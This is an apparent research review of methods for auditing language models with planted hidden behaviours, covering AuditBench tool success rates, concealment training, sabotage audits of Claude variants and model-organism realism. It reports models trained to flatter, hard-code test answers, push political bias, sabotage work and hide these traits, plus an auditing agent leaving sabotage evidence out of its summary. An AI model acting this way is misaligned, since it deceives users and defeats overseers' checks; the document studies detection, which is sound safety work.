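Comparing tools requires more than one target model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) therefore provides 56 models made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only when triggered, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

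Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of concealing it. The researchers planted it either with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any concealment, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%. To conceal the behaviour, the researchers trained the models on answers with the confessions edited out. In a stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), they also trained the models against the original confessions.

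The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrowed its findings to at most ten guesses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether any of them captured the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model in each set-up, so every success rate below comes from 896 runs:

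| Extra tool | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target's continuations of many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Messages that the target writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Answers that the target must begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 50 suspicious conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
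| Honesty steering | Answers with and without a push towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that a helper model, instead of the agent, writes a varied batch of prompts. The three techniques did better than ordinary chat only with this helper.

None of the three best tools looks inside the model, but part of their advantage may come from how the target models were trained. Text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker concealment training. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce them when asked to continue a text. On models trained on demonstrations and concealed with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat.

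### Filtering the autoencoder's output

One of the other tools was a sparse autoencoder. Its raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so Sheshadri and colleagues filtered it first:

1. They ran the target on 50 fixed prompts and recorded the 50 strongest features at every token.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded features for punctuation, formatting, single words and generic assistant behaviour, with instructions to exclude anything doubtful.
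3. Haiku scored how well the features at each token fitted a common theme, from 0 to 1, and the program dropped every token that scored below 0.4.

The agent received the labels of the remaining features. It could not run the autoencoder on its own prompts, so it could not use the tool to check a suspicion.

The filter may also have removed real evidence. Haiku's instructions in the third step are to reject features about the assistant's communication style, but several planted behaviours, including flattery and growing enthusiasm over a conversation, are matters of style. The autoencoder may also lack features for things the later training introduced, because the company Goodfire built it for the original Llama. Overall, the autoencoder gave the agent little benefit on any type of target.

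### Why good evidence may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. In one test, a judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of a tool's output would lead an auditor towards that behaviour. Some tools that did well in such tests did not improve the agent's success rate, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Hindsight probably accounts for some of the gap. One model cheats on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is an obvious clue to a judge that knows about the cheating. But the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A second test is fairer because Haiku makes ten guesses from the tool's output without knowing the answer.

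The autoencoder's best case was a model that argues against specific laws to regulate AI. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with the autoencoder. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and led the agent to question the model about AI policy until the bias appeared.

This is good evidence that a feature list can start a successful investigation, but the size of the improvement is less certain. If the autoencoder made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur by luck in about 0.8% of comparisons. AuditBench allows 672 comparisons between a tool and ordinary chat on a single model, so luck alone could produce up to about five such gaps. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools. Other tools did better on it, with activation oracles succeeding in 14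 runs and scaffolded text completion in 15. (An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.)

Agents using noisy tools also followed false leads. Under honesty steering, target models often admitted to misconduct they don't engage in. Agents noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and investigated the admissions. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment, this lowered the success rate by 11 points compared with ordinary chat.

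The Petri transcripts had a more mixed effect. They helped agents find a model that defers to users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with ordinary chat almost never raised. The transcripts accurately recorded what the target had said, so a tool can distract an agent from a working method without producing false output.

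In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used the tool. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by late-2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

### Ten guesses and no penalty

An AuditBench run succeeds if any of the agent's ten guesses is right, so wrong guesses are not penalised. The instructions encourage agents to use most of their guesses and not to delete a weak candidate just because another looks stronger. They also say that the target definitely has a planted behaviour, which is true of all 56 models. An agent therefore can never correctly report that nothing is wrong, as Google DeepMind's diffing agents could when they compared identical models.

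If an agent submits ten different guesses and one is right, the run counts as a complete success, although its false discovery proportion is 90%. If every run submitted ten guesses and each successful run had one right, only about 6% of all guesses would match the planted behaviour, even with scaffolded text completion.

An agent could achieve a high success rate without investigating. A fixed list of ten guesses that happened to include five of the 14 behaviours would succeed on 20 of the 56 models, or 36%, about the same as the agent with ordinary chat. The agents clearly did more than this, since their success depended heavily on the tool and the target. Still, a useful control would be to have the agent investigate the original Llama and score its guesses against each of the 14 behaviours.

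False leads lower the score only when they displace the right answer, as with honesty steering. If the investigator still finds the right answer, a tool that added nine false findings to every correct one would score as well as a tool that added none.

A guess marked wrong may still describe a real problem that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the agents' transcripts for such problems. The researchers could reproduce one that it found, in which some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. An error in the KTO training data caused this, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The other suspected behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new answers. An agent that reports something it saw once is therefore probably reporting a fluke or something very rare. But the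 researchers checked the transcripts rather than the submitted guesses, so the share of guesses that were false is unknown.

### A score that counts false discoveries

A better benchmark would include models with no planted behaviour. The researchers should train these on ordinary data, using the same methods as for the other models, so that the agent can't tell them apart by the side effects of training. They should also tell the agent that some targets may have no planted behaviour. The agent should choose how many guesses to submit and give each one a probability. The researchers should then test every guess on new prompts, comparing the target with the original model, so that they don't count a real but unplanted behaviour as false.

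Researchers could then report the share of planted behaviours the agent found, the average false discovery proportion on models with a planted behaviour, and the share of clean models on which the agent made any false report. If an agent made no false reports on 29 clean models, the researchers could be 95% confident that its true rate of false reports on such models was below about 10%.

To rank tools by a single number, they could use

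(planted behaviours found × value of each) − (false guesses × cost of checking each)

In an invented comparison of 100 audits, tool A finds 58 planted behaviours with ten guesses per audit, and tool B finds 45 with two guesses per audit. A produces 942 false guesses and B produces 155. A has the higher success rate, but each of its 13 extra findings comes with about 61 extra false guesses. If checking a guess takes two hours, A is better only if each extra finding is worth more than about 121 hours of work. The AuditBench agents were told to record their confidence in each guess, so researchers could begin by rescoring the existing runs using only the most confident guess from each.

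*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Anthropic test on three versions of Claude trained to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit. A human auditor used these to classify all five models correctly within two hours, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Coin flips would get all five right one time in 32. Because the test included only two benign models, the auditor's true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 78%.

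The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent left this evidence out of its overall report, and the average scores barely changed. Averages are poor at detecting rare events. If ten of 2,100 conversations score 10 and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

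Background noise made the averages even less useful, because all five models misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. On scores alone, both the saboteurs and the benign versions would have stood out from that model.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

A better score would still measure only how well agents find planted behaviours. Researchers usually plant them by briefly training the model on one subject, which can leave traces that ordinary training would not.

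In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects the results of interpretability tools. They planted three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context, in two small models with about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. Even so, the tools gave very different results from one version to another, and no training method consistently made the quirks easiest to detect.

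The tools tended to do worst when the researchers had added the quirk to the data for one stage of the model's original training, which is probably closest to how a natural flaw would arise. Quirks learned from another model's answers were also hard to find. Activation oracles identified these 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. A tool's success on one set of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

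*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses "realism" differently, to mean how closely the altered model resembles the original apart from the planted behaviour. The paper compares the two models on general knowledge, conversation quality, style of written reasoning, and whether the activations reveal the subject of the training. On 80 released models that follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, conversation quality was 85.7% of the original's, but the score for natural reasoning was only 46.7%. Retraining with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, recovered much of the loss.

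Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 of these models three times each, and a judge rated its conclusions from 1 to 5. The agent was best at recovering the racial bias and worst at recovering the age bias. Interpretability tools helped with the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the average rating for the age bias by 0.21 points.

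Realism didn't make the biases consistently easier or harder to see. A tool that translates activations into words revealed more of the racial bias in models that kept more medical knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations. The 163 models also share only three biases, so they provide much less evidence than 163 unrelated cases would. In the strongest correlation they report (0.79), an agent with access to the model's answers but not its internals did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning.

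In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour that they had not planted. They looked for it by running models on prompts that came mostly from real conversations, then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the inputs to a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

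The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. A second AI model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without an interpretability tool. The scores below, for 1,294 claims about Gemma, give the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5:

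| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. In one example, a user asked Gemma about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

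Karvonen and colleagues argue that planted behaviours are easier to spot because they show up in the activations as a subject that is absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the tools rarely connect it to the behaviour. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims.

This explanation is plausible, but the contrast with planted behaviours is less sharp than the paper suggests. The paper says such tools clearly helped in earlier auditing games, but the sparse autoencoder in AuditBench gave little benefit overall. The tasks also differ. An AuditBench agent has to come up with a hypothesis, and a list of features can suggest one, as in the regulation case. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors only had to judge a hypothesis they were given.

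Karvonen and colleagues doubt that agents need much help forming hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. But the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. Someone had also already noticed each behaviour, whereas an auditor with thousands of flags often has no strange behaviour to describe yet.
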